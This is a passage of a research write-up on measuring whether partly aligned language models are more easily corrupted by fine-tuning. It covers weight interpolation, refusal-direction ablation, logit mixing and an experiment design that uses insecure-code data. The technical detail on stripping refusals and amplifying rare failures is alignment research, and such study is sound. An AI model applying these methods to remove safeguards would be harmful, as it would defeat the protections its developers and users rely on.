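Calibration is a weak candidate cause, but it can still distort a susceptibility measurement. Suppose two models both favor a benign answer, but one gives it a probability of 60% and the other 95%, with the rest going to a misaligned answer. If answers are sampled at random, the first model misbehaves 40% of the time and the second 5%, but neither misbehaves if it always gives its most likely answer. Models nearer the base end spread their probability more widely, so part of a difference in misaligned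 answers could come from confidence alone.

#### Missing ability or missing elicitation

A base model may score low because it lacks the ability or because of poor elicitation, meaning the test failed to draw the ability out. Hu and colleagues give the base models solved examples that show the expected format on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MATH, but not on IFEval. A base model's 20% on IFEval is therefore weak evidence of whether it could follow instructions after seeing a few examples.

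Giving the base model four examples didn't close the gap on MATH, though four may not be enough to make it work through a long problem carefully. Olmo 3 also gained 22 points on MATH after instruction tuning, by which point it could already answer in the right format, so post-training seems to do more than teach format.

Further evidence comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, who tested five base and chat pairs on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned each chat model for one pass through 20,000 mathematics problems:

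| Model | Base | Chat | Chat after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 47% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 74% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 20% | 30% |

The gap between the Qwen base and chat models shrinks from 26 points to 5 as the models get larger, which would be expected if the larger base models already had most of the skill. But on level 5 MATH, the gap between Gemma's base and chat models is still 38 points at 27 billion parameters. The largest base models may have the skill for school problems but not for competition problems.

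The last column shows that a short course of training raised all five scores, so even a chat model's score isn't a ceiling. One way to compare models at different values of λ is therefore to fine-tune a copy of each on the same few worked solutions and test the copies. If the base model's copy catches up after a few dozen examples, the skill was probably there already. If it needs thousands, the training is probably teaching it. A check that takes less compute is to try several prompt formats on a separate set of questions, then test each model with the format that suits it best.

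### Ways to hold capability fixed

#### Staying within a tolerance

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, retrained six models to resist tampering with their internal activity, then blended each model's retrained weights with its original weights to limit any loss of capability. For each model, they chose the largest share of retrained weights, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) within 0.05 of the original model's. The chosen shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

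The rule kept CommonsenseQA accuracy within its tolerance, but it did not keep accuracy fixed on other benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's base model moved from 0.68 to 0.66 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.41 to 0.50 on GSM8K. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 0.84 on CommonsenseQA and fell from 0.91 to 0.87 on GSM8K. Choosing the largest permitted share also tends to use up the tolerance, and two of the six models ended exactly 0.05 below their original score. That is reasonable for someone who wants as much of the retraining as possible, but less suitable for an experimenter who wants two equally capable models.

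A tolerance of five points can let almost anything through if the test is insensitive to λ. Applied to Gemma-3-12B on the straight line, with the chat model as the standard, it would allow these values:

| Test | Values of λ within 5 points of the chat model |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0 to 1 |
| GPQA | 0 to 1 |
| BBH | 0.3 to 1 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.8 to 1 |
| IFEval | 0.9 to 1 |

On MMLU-Pro alone, the base model itself would count as a match for the chat model.

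#### Matching on several tests

Only λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 match on every test in the table. Excluding IFEval, because instruction following belongs with alignment, extends the range down to 0.8. In either case, alignment may vary very little if Gemma's refusal rate is as flat near the chat end as Peng and colleagues found in Llama 2.

Interpolation has only one adjustable parameter, λ, which sets every test score at once. An experimenter can therefore choose λ to match scores on one test, but would match a second only by luck. Varying a second parameter would help. One could keep λ at 0.9, where capability is close to the chat model's, and remove different amounts of the refusal direction. But ablation itself reduces performance on long reasoning, so the matched tests would still have to include long reasoning tasks.

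#### How large a test has to be

Matching also requires a test large enough to show a difference if there is one. Suppose that one model answers 42% of questions correctly and another 44%, and that each model gets its own random set of questions. A standard formula gives the number of questions per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

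Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is their difference. This gives 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2464) / 0.0004, or about 9,600 questions.

Giving both models the same questions makes this much cheaper, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise. The number then depends on q, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right:

n = 7.84 × (q − d²) / d²

If the models disagree in this way on 20% of questions, about 3,900 questions are enough, and if they disagree on 10%, about 2,000 are enough. Models at neighbouring values of λ should disagree less often than models at the two ends of the path, so comparing them should take fewer questions.

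The tests that Hu and colleagues used vary a lot in how small a difference they can detect:

| Test | Questions | Detectable difference, separate questions | Detectable difference, same questions, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 5.4 points | 3.4 points |
| GPQA | 546 | 8.0 points | 5.3 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 8.5 points | 5.3 points |

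Only MMLU-Pro could reliably reveal a two-point difference, but in the Gemma models it moves far less along the path than MATH or IFEval.

#### Testing for equivalence

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models are equal, especially with a small test. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least some margin, say two points, which the experimenter chooses in advance. The experimenter accepts the models as matched only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

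This usually takes more questions. If the models are truly equal and disagree on 20% of questions, an 80% chance of passing requires about 4,300 questions. If they are truly one point apart, it requires about 12,300, roughly the whole of MMLU-Pro, because the interval has much less room.

The size of the margin is a judgement, but it can be compared with the gap between models of different sizes in the same family. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma chat models are 8 points apart on MMLU-Pro, so a two-point margin is about a quarter of the effect of more than doubling the model's size. At λ = 0.4, Gemma-3-12B scores 4.4 points above its own chat model, more than half of that gap.

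Passing an equivalence test on one benchmark does not guarantee similar performance on another. Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0 and λ = 0.8 would pass on MMLU-Pro with a two-point margin, even if the test ignored that both models answered the same questions, but they are 36 points apart on level 5 MATH.

### Why a clean split may be impossible

Matching would be unnecessary if post-training stored safety in one set of weight directions and mathematics in another, because an experimenter could then undo the safety part alone. A group of directions of this kind is called a subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace as follows:

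1. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's, one matrix at a time.
2. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how much of the change each one carries. The top-ranked directions formed the candidate safety subspace.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful questions and answers.
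4. They kept only the part of each fine-tuning change that lay inside the candidate subspace, and measured how much of the new behaviour survived. As a control, they did the same with random subspaces of the same size.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the top-ranked subspace mattered for both the harmful training and the mathematics, which suggests that it is not specific to safety. With a quarter of the directions, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 13% to 21%, while random subspaces raised it to 16% or 17%. It also raised harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5, from 2.80 to 3.29, while random subspaces raised it to between 3.05 and 3.11. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights along these directions has a large effect.

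They then tried the reverse, removing the candidate subspace from the changes made by fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Harmfulness fell, but accuracy also fell, and faster than when they removed random subspaces. They also compared the main directions of the harmful, mathematical and alignment changes. The harmful and mathematical changes overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment change. If safety had its own subspace, one would expect alignment training and harmful training to share it.

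The result is strong evidence against the simplest kind of split, but some details complicate it. In Llama 2 7B, using half the directions, the top-ranked subspace raised harmfulness to 2.61, compared with about 2.1 for random subspaces, but it raised the mathematics score to only 26%, compared with 25%. At least in that model, the choice of directions mattered more for harm than for mathematics.

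Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated the tests on base models that they had trained only on safe answers, to isolate safety from the rest of post-training. This training reduced Llama 2 7B's harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. A subspace derived from such weak safety training may not show where thorough safety training would change the weights.

The comparison of main directions could also miss something as small as a single refusal direction, which needn't appear among the strongest ones.

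#### Evidence for a partial split

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most reduce the error on some examples. In a Llama model, 10 directions accounted for 85% of the energy (the sum of squares) of the safety gradients, and 100 directions for 96%. Gradients for mathematics and code were spread over many more directions.

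This doesn't necessarily contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because the safety directions could be compact yet lie inside the much larger space that mathematics uses. If they do, removing them would still remove some mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues also warn that mathematical and coding updates are more likely to interfere with safety because they are so widely spread.

How developers do safety training may matter as much for capability as how safe the model becomes. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared training that updates every weight with training through LoRA, the small add-on described earlier. The resulting changes overlapped with the main directions of the model's existing weights typically by less than 0.1 for LoRA and generally by more than 0.4 for full training, on a scale where 0 means completely separate. LoRA also changed the model's internal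 activity less on harmless requests, even though its weight changes were larger.

That suggests using LoRA when interpolating from an instruction-tuned model to its safety-trained version. A researcher could scale the LoRA adapter by a factor between 0 and 1, and the model's mathematics and instruction following would come mostly from weights that the scaling doesn't change. The researcher would still have to do the safety training, and it may be less thorough than a developer's.

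*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) tries to separate safety from capability during training. It uses small sets of examples to compute a gradient for each of several abilities, such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. These gradients span a "general-capability subspace", which the method recomputes at intervals because the directions shift during training. Safety training then moves the weights only at right angles to that subspace. If a safety update were (3, 4) and the capability direction were (1, 0), the method would apply (0, 4).

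The protection covers only the abilities in the reference examples, and it is exact only for very small steps. Ten reference sets protect at most ten directions in a space with billions of dimensions. A model trained this way could keep its reasoning and coding scores and still lose an ability that the reference examples don't cover.

Even a good split may not survive further training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the directions that matter for safety change as fine-tuning moves the weights, so a defence that protects a fixed set of directions ends up protecting the wrong ones. In a susceptibility experiment, models matched on capability before the bad fine-tuning may therefore not match afterwards, so the experimenter should repeat the capability tests at the end.

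The most complete separation keeps safety out of the model's own weights. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, train a small adapter network that reads the model's internal activity and produces its own next-token scores. They mix these with the original model's scores, and the mixing weight sets the strength of the alignment. In one version, a classifier turns the adapter on only when a request looks unsafe, so the model handles ordinary requests exactly as before. They report that this version improved safety by 93% on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, while keeping 98% of performance on a general conversation test.

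An experimenter could vary the adapter's strength with almost no effect on capability for ordinary requests. But the question about susceptibility concerns models whose own weights alignment training changed, and varying the adapter's strength leaves those weights the same.

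## Is a half-interpolated model a half-aligned model?

An experimenter who finds a blend that matches the chat model's test scores still has a model that nobody trained. At λ = 0.5, every weight has made half of its move from the base model to the chat model, but the model's behaviour needn't have made half of its move. There are three main ways to read such a model:

- Dilution: the blend has weaker versions of the chat model's dispositions. It refuses any given harmful request more often than the base model does and less often than the chat model does.
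- Patchwork: the blend behaves like the chat model on some requests and like the base model on others.
- Artefact: the blend does things that neither parent does and that no ordinary training run would produce.

The overall refusal rate can't tell these apart. A model that refuses every request half the time and a model that always refuses the same half of the requests both score 50%. An experimenter can separate them by sampling two answers to the same request, then sampling answers to two different wordings of it, and counting how often the two answers agree (both refuse or both comply). For a blend that refuses half of all harmful requests, the readings in their purest form predict the following:

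| Reading | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, two wordings | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 50% | 50% | Like the parents |
| Patchwork by subject | 100% | 100% | Like the parents |
| Patchwork by wording | 100% | 50% | Like the parents |
| Artefact | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Worse than both parents |

A realistic diluted model would refuse serious requests more often than mild ones. If its refusal rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across requests, two answers to the same wording would agree 67% of the time, and rewording would barely change that. The test only works with random sampling, because without it, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, a model always gives the same answer to the same wording, so every blend looks like a patchwork.

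Ordinary trained models can also be sensitive to wording, so the parents need the same test. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that whether some distilled reasoning models (models trained on the outputs of a stronger one) refuse depends heavily on the first sentence of their reasoning. First sentences with nearly the same meaning led to consistently different outcomes, and they had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from the same teacher. These sentences were part of the models' own reasoning, not rewordings by a user. Even so, inconsistency in a blend suggests an artefact only if it is greater than in both parents.

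A model can also show both dilution and patchwork. In the earlier invented example, the refusal score rose from −6 at the base model to 14 at the chat model, and a request's chance of refusal was between 10% and 90% over only about a fifth of the line. If different requests cross that zone at different values of λ, then at any one λ most requests have a chance of refusal below 10% or above 90%, so the answers are mostly a patchwork even though the score is diluted.

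### Evidence for smooth change

The best evidence that blends resemble trained models comes from experiments on writing style. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B towards opposite ends of five styles, such as polite and impolite. For each style, they blended the two models' weights in different ratios and used a classifier to score the blends' text from 0 to 1. They also fine-tuned models on data mixed in the same ratios, so each blend had a trained counterpart.

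The blends' scores differed from their counterparts' by 0.051 on average, with a gap of 0.006 for formality and 0.105 for humour. Two methods that combine next-token scores instead of weights had average gaps of 0.109 and 0.152. As the blending ratio changed, politeness, formality and simplicity changed roughly linearly, while sentiment and humour levelled off near the ends.

The scores are averages, so they don't show whether a model is lukewarm in every response or polite in some and rude in others. A model that perfectly learned a dataset of half polite and half rude documents would write politely half the time and rudely half the time, and get the same average as one that was always lukewarm. A model trained to an intermediate score may therefore be a mixture too. The experiment also changed only style, with small updates, whereas post-training teaches a chat format and new skills as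 well.

Preference scores behave similarly over a shorter distance. When Zheng and colleagues blended instruction-tuned models with their preference-trained versions, the blends usually scored between the two. In Zephyr, the step from the instruction-tuned model to the preference-trained one is only 3.6% as long as the line from base to chat, so this result is weak evidence about the middle of the longer line.

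There is some evidence that blends of base and chat models stay coherent along the full line between them. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) measured the blends' loss (the average negative log-probability of each next token, in nats) on Wikipedia text. In four models (two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), loss fell steadily from the chat end to the base end, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats in total. If averaging had scrambled the networks, one would expect a bump in the middle, and there was none.

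Llama-3.2-1B was an exception, with its loss rising by about 2.68 nats per token towards the base end. That would mean the base model gives each token a probability about 15 times lower than the chat model does, which is hard to believe of a base model on Wikipedia text. Wang describes blending the model's transformer blocks, so the input and output layers may have kept the chat model's values. In that case the "base" end was a hybrid of the two models, and the result shows the risk of blending only some layers.

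The smoothness also depends on how the developer made the chat model. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which had long further pretraining on code and mathematics, are much further from their base model than an ordinary chat model is, and loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along their paths. So the artefact reading is probably correct for blends with models like these. It is much less plausible for the four ordinary pairs, at least for fluent text, since loss on Wikipedia doesn't measure refusals.

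### Evidence for change in stages

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, found a much less even path between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruct version answers directly, and the thinking version reasons at length first and ends its reasoning with a special marker. Here λ = 0 is the instruct model and λ = 1 the thinking model. These are the results on IFEval, with eight attempts at each prompt:

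| λ | Answers with the marker | Correct, average | Correct at least once in 8 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.5% | 89.5% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 79.7% | 87.1% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | 70.2% | 84.3% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 69.9% | 68.8% | 93.0% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 93.7% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 86.9% | 94.6% | 1,556 |
| 1 | 100% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 2,091 |

Wu and colleagues divide the interpolation path into three stages. Answers first get longer without the marker. Then the marker appears in nearly all of them within a fifth of the path, and after that the model mostly converges on the thinking model.

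Some of the results fit the artefact reading. At λ = 0.4, the answers are more than three times as long as either parent's, and accuracy is over 13 points below the worse parent's. Sampling settings don't explain the drop, since accuracy varied by only 1.6 points across twelve combinations of them.

In the same table, the model at λ = 0.5 gets a prompt right 68.8% of the time on average but gets 93.0% of prompts right at least once, a gap of 24 points. The gap is 6 points for the instruct model and 8 for the thinking model. The blend therefore often succeeds and fails on the same prompt, whereas a pure patchwork would always succeed on some prompts and always fail on the others. These results are for instruction following, and refusals might behave differently.

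The behaviour may have changed more gradually than the sudden appearance of the marker suggests. In an example answer at λ = 0.4, the model reasons much as the thinking model does, but ends its reasoning with a marker meant for tool use. A count of the correct marker would record this answer as having no reasoning. The answer lengths suggest that reasoning may have grown gradually from about λ = 0.2, with the correct marker appearing later. The late marker would also help explain the fall in accuracy, because some IFEval prompts limit length, and a grader that can't find the end of the reasoning may count it as part of the answer.

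The threshold explanation for why refusals stay flat near the chat end of the Llama 2 interpolation is similar, in that a gradual internal change produces a sudden visible one.

The stages also occur at different values of λ in different models, so two blends with the same λ can be on opposite sides of the change. At λ = 0.5, 4.9% of the IFEval answers had the marker in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, compared with 69.9% in the 4-billion-parameter pair.

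The layers also do not contribute independently. When Wu and colleagues blended only the middle third of the smaller model's layers at λ = 0.8, 11% of its answers to competition mathematics problems had the marker. Blending only the last third gave 31%, and blending both thirds gave 100%.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* found a similar interaction for refusals when it moved whole layers from an aligned Llama model into an unaligned one. The tests used only requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. With the first half of the layers from the aligned model, the hybrid refused 18 of 30 requests in one test set and 2 of 30 in another. With the second half instead, it refused none in the first set and 2 in the second. A model with half its layers from an aligned model can therefore refuse most requests of one kind and almost none of another, as the patchwork view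 predicts. A blend at λ = 0.5 might be more even, because it averages every weight instead of replacing whole layers.

### Comparing blends with real partway models

Comparing a blend with real models from partway through post-training would be more convincing. For refusals, nobody seems to have published this comparison, though suitable models exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses three series of models, Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2. In each series, the base model and every post-training stage are public: the instruction-tuned model, the preference-trained model and the final release.

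But these checkpoints aren't necessarily near the middle of the line. Zephyr's instruction-tuned model is very close to the finished one, so it is far from the blend at λ = 0.5. To get a real model near the middle, a researcher would probably have to stop instruction tuning partway.

In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token pretraining run were consistently worse, on general tasks and mathematical reasoning, than models trained from the start for only 20 or 40 billion tokens. A full run usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, which lets the model settle, and a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run misses that. If post-training works the same way, a poor match between a blend and a checkpoint could be due to a flaw in the checkpoint.

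Even when a short training run is properly finished, its effect isn't proportional to the amount of data. Zheng and colleagues trained copies of Zephyr on part of the preference data. Training on 5% of the data produced about 5% of the full gain in win rate over the instruction-tuned model, 20% produced 49%, and 40% produced 69%. Half the training, half the distance in weights and half the change in behaviour are therefore not equivalent.

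A fair comparison would choose the blend with the same overall refusal rate as the checkpoint, then compare their refusals request by request. Comparing two real checkpoints with similar refusal rates in the same way would give a baseline. If the blend's refusals matched a checkpoint's about as closely as the two checkpoints' refusals matched each other, it would be reasonable to treat the blend as a stand-in for a trained model.

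### Mixing scores instead of weights

Logit mixing avoids averaging the weights. It runs two complete models side by side and averages the scores (logits) that they give to each possible next token. Let A be the less aligned model, B the more aligned one, and w the share given to B:

score_w(u) = (1 − w) · score_A(u) + w · score_B(u)

for each token u. The mixed model samples a token from these scores, gives it to both models as part of the text so far, and repeats.

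For preference training, there is a theoretical reason to call the result partly aligned. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the usual aim of such training, which is to raise a reward r while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The weight of the penalty is β. The ideal solution gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

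π_β(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying the reference probability to the power 1 − w by the trained probability to the power w gives

π_ref^(1−w) · π_β^w ∝ π_ref · exp(w · r / β)

This is the same solution with penalty β/w, so at w = 0.5 the mixed model is what ideal training would have produced with twice the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It is half-aligned in the sense that the reward counted for half as much.

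The result holds exactly only for mixtures of whole answers. Logit mixing works one token at a time, so it only approximates such a mixture, but Liu and colleagues report that the mixed model behaves very similarly to one retrained with the other penalty. They also tried mixing weights, which worked but with some loss of performance.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found the opposite ranking, with blended weights closer to the trained models than two score-based methods. The most likely explanation is that the two teams compared their mixtures with different kinds of trained models. Liu and colleagues used models trained under a different penalty, which is the case the formula covers. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis used models trained on mixed data, and their score-based methods weren't simple averages of the two fine-tuned models. The formula also doesn't cover a base model and its finished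 chat model, because developers don't use one reward and one penalty for all the training between them.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows what partial alignment can look like within a single answer. They asked a Zephyr model how to make a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, and the aligned model's answer strongly advised against it. At w = 1/6, the mixture's answer included a statement that it didn't condone crime, then gave a general overview anyway. At w = 10, far past the aligned model, the words began to run together.

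Logit mixing takes about twice the memory and time, but for a susceptibility experiment the bigger problem is that the mixture has no weights of its own to fine-tune. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training one model to reproduce the mixture's next-token probabilities. This also weakens the interpretation of the mixture as an artefact, because an ordinary training run can target the same probabilities. But the extra training could itself change how easy the model is to corrupt.

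#### Why the odds of a token change in a straight line

A language model turns scores into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to e^score. Averaging the scores is therefore the same as multiplying powers of the probabilities:

p_w(u) = p_A(u)^(1−w) · p_B(u)^w / Z_w

where Z_w is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens u and v:

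log [p_w(u) / p_w(v)] = (1 − w) · log [p_A(u) / p_A(v)] + w · log [p_B(u) / p_B(v)]

The left side is the log-odds of u against v, which changes linearly from model A's value to model B's. The evenly rising score in the invented refusal example was only an assumption about blended weights, but with logit mixing, the log-odds of a refusing first token against a complying one rise exactly linearly.

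#### Why the rate for whole answers need not

The rate at which a model complies with a request is the total probability of all its complying answers, and the logarithm of this rate can be nonlinear in w for two reasons. First, Z_w cancels when comparing two tokens, but the probability of a particular answer includes a separate Z_w for each token. Each Z_w equals 1 at both ends of the path and is at most 1 in between. Second, some complying answers become rarer faster than others as w changes, so the total depends increasingly on the ones that become rarer most slowly.

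Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show that the curvature of the log rate at any point is the difference between two quantities. Variation in how fast the different failing answers respond bends the log rate upwards, and the normalising terms bend it downwards. It is straight where the two cancel or where both are small.

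The simplest case has one decisive token and only two options. With the invented numbers, the log-odds of complying are 6 − 20w:

| w | Log-odds of complying | Compliance rate | Log₁₀ of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 1.8% | −1.75 |
| 0.7 | −8 | 0.034% | −3.47 |
| 1 | −14 | 0.00008% | −6.08 |

The log-odds of compliance are linear in w over the whole range. The log of the compliance rate is nearly flat while the model mostly complies, bends around 50%, and then falls by about 0.87 for each 0.1 increase in w.

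Researchers found the same pattern in real answers in 2026, when they mixed Qwen 3 4B with a copy that lacked the refusal direction. The logarithm of the compliance rate was approximately linear in the mixing weight when the rate was below 50%. They fitted a line where compliance was common enough to measure with few samples, then extended it to estimate the original model's compliance rate. From the harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, they used these estimates to pick out the ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. This took up to 30 times fewer sampled answers than testing the model directly. The linear relationship was observed in only one model and its ablated copy, so it may not hold for others.

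Reichherzer and colleagues extended the idea to failures that fine-tuning has made rare. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then mixed it with the less secure version and pushed w below 0, past the less secure model, until insecure code became common. They find a suitable w without grading any answers, then grade one batch of 1,024 answers at that setting and calculate the slope of the line from the token probabilities of the failures. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The tests covered one model and short pieces of code.

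In a task that reads a data file, the fine-tuned model's few remaining failures came from code that loaded the file safely but didn't catch an error. The amplified model, which is a mixture, rarely failed that way, and the estimate for one checkpoint was about eight times too low. A half-aligned model's misbehaviour may likewise differ in kind from the chat model's, and a refusal rate wouldn't reveal the difference.

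### KL divergence as a common scale

A mixing weight, like k, only has meaning on its own path. One unit of w is the whole change that a particular fine-tune made. A light fine-tune might move some token's log-odds by 2 and a heavy one by 10, so at w = 0.5 the shifts would be 1 and 5. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore warn against comparing mixing weights across fine-tunes, and the same objection applies to λ and s.

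They propose measuring how far the model's outputs have moved, using KL divergence:

D = average over answers y from the edited model of log [p_edited(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

For example, suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 50% to each of two possible answers, and the edited model assigns them 90% and 10%. Then D = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37 nats. The calculation uses only the two models' probabilities, so nobody has to judge the answers.

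Reichherzer and colleagues tried this on six fine-tunes of the same model, three towards secure code and three towards insecure code. The failure rates followed six different curves when plotted against the mixing weight, but the curves roughly coincided when plotted against KL divergence, over a range in which the failure rate changed by a factor of about 10,000. Their experiments used logit mixing, but the calculation works for any edit that leaves the vocabulary unchanged, including weight interpolation, alignment vectors and ablation.

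However, KL divergence also counts changes in how the model words its failures and successes, as Reichherzer and colleagues point out. It therefore isn't a measure of alignment. These wording changes are small on short code with one kind of mistake, but between a base model and a chat model, most of the divergence could come from the chat format, longer answers or a politer tone. Two blends could then have the same divergence from the base model and very different refusal rates.

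### Measured behaviour as the dose

It is therefore safest to define the dose of alignment by measured behaviour, which was also the better way to choose among blends. This makes it possible to compare a blend, a model with part of an alignment vector and a partly ablated model, whose settings are not on a common scale.

Which blend counts as half-aligned also depends on the scale. In the invented example, the blend at λ = 0.3 refuses half of all requests, while the blend at λ = 0.5 is halfway between the base and chat models in log-odds of refusal and refuses 98%. It isn't clear whether susceptibility would follow the refusal rate or the log-odds, so an experiment should report both.

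Log-odds are useful because they keep changing after the refusal rate has levelled off. In the same example, the models at λ = 0.75 and λ = 1 comply with about 0.01% and 0.00008% of requests. With 20 answers to each of the 520 requests in AdvBench, the expected numbers of complying answers are 1.3 and 0.009, too few to tell the models apart. An experimenter could instead compare the probabilities that each model gives to a standard refusing opening and a standard complying one. They could also estimate these low compliance rates by mixing each model's scores with those of its own ablated copy and extending the resulting line.

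Coherence needs to be measured separately from the target behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares edits to weights and to internal activity by measuring, in log-odds, both a model's tendency towards the target behaviour and its ability to produce coherent, valid answers. Across methods, stronger edits increased the tendency but reduced the ability.

For each model in the series, the experimenter would record the refusal rate and log-odds, the agreement between repeated and reworded requests, and a coherence score. Honesty and benign conduct need measuring too, because emergent misalignment damages them more than it damages refusals. KL divergence on harmless prompts is also useful, because it shows how much else differs between two models that refuse equally often.

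## Running the susceptibility experiment and reading its result

No published study seems to have given the same further training to a series of models between a base model and its chat version, then compared how misaligned they became. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest, but the edited models it fine-tuned lay past the aligned weights, not between the unaligned and aligned ones. The experiment therefore has to combine parts that different teams have tried separately.

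### The experiment step by step

1. Blend one base and chat pair at several values of λ, and pick four or five blends by their measured refusal rate and log-odds of refusal.
2. Make a second series from the chat model by removing different shares of its refusal direction.
3. Measure the alignment, capability and coherence of every model.
4. Fine-tune one copy of each model on bad data and another copy on harmless data of the same kind. Repeat both with several random seeds, which fix the order of the examples and the other chance elements of training.
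5. Measure everything again, at several points during training as well as at the end.

Ten models, two datasets and three seeds make 60 training runs, so most experimenters would want a small model, which limits the choice of bad data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used insecure code, only 7 of 23 runs on open models produced significant misalignment, and the smallest models barely changed. If no model in the series becomes misaligned, there is no susceptibility to compare. Reckless medical advice made all twelve of their models misaligned, but this data is much closer to test questions about harm, so more of the effect may be the model repeating what it has just learned.

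#### Measuring alignment before the training

The alignment test has to work for models near both the base end and the chat end. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and obedience, and had another model score each ending from 0 to 10. Base models can complete sentences, so the test doesn't require a model to follow instructions. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model fine-tuned on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun.

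One judge should score the whole series, because two judges agreed only moderately on 100 endings (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Refusals need their own test, as Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o show (in %, where higher is better):

| Test | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (unfinished sentences) | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
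| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

#### Why each model needs a harmless twin

The TruthfulQA row shows why step 4 includes harmless data. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o scored 12 points lower than the original model. It scored 19.5 points lower than the copy trained on secure code, a larger gap because secure code made that copy more truthful than the original.

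The choice of comparison can also decide the main result. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models lose more alignment (a correlation of magnitude 0.60) when they compared each model with itself before training. When they instead measured the gap between the insecure and secure copies, the correlation shrank to 0.15, and they could not distinguish it from zero (p = 0.50). Well-aligned models may therefore lose more alignment in any fine-tuning, with bad data adding roughly the same harm to all of them. An experiment without the secure copies would have missed this.

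The twin should train on the same prompts, with good answers in place of bad ones. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 datasets, and the twins showed almost no misalignment. The researchers also dropped test questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was not scored on its medical advice.

### The level, the change and the speed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models give misaligned answers 40%, 20% and 2% of the time before the further training, and all three do so 50% of the time afterwards. The rates rise by 10, 30 and 48 points. As in *Alignment Pretraining*, the change makes the best-aligned model look the most susceptible, while the final rates show no difference. Dividing each increase by the largest possible increase gives 0.17, 0.38 and 0.49, so the best-aligned model still looks the most susceptible.

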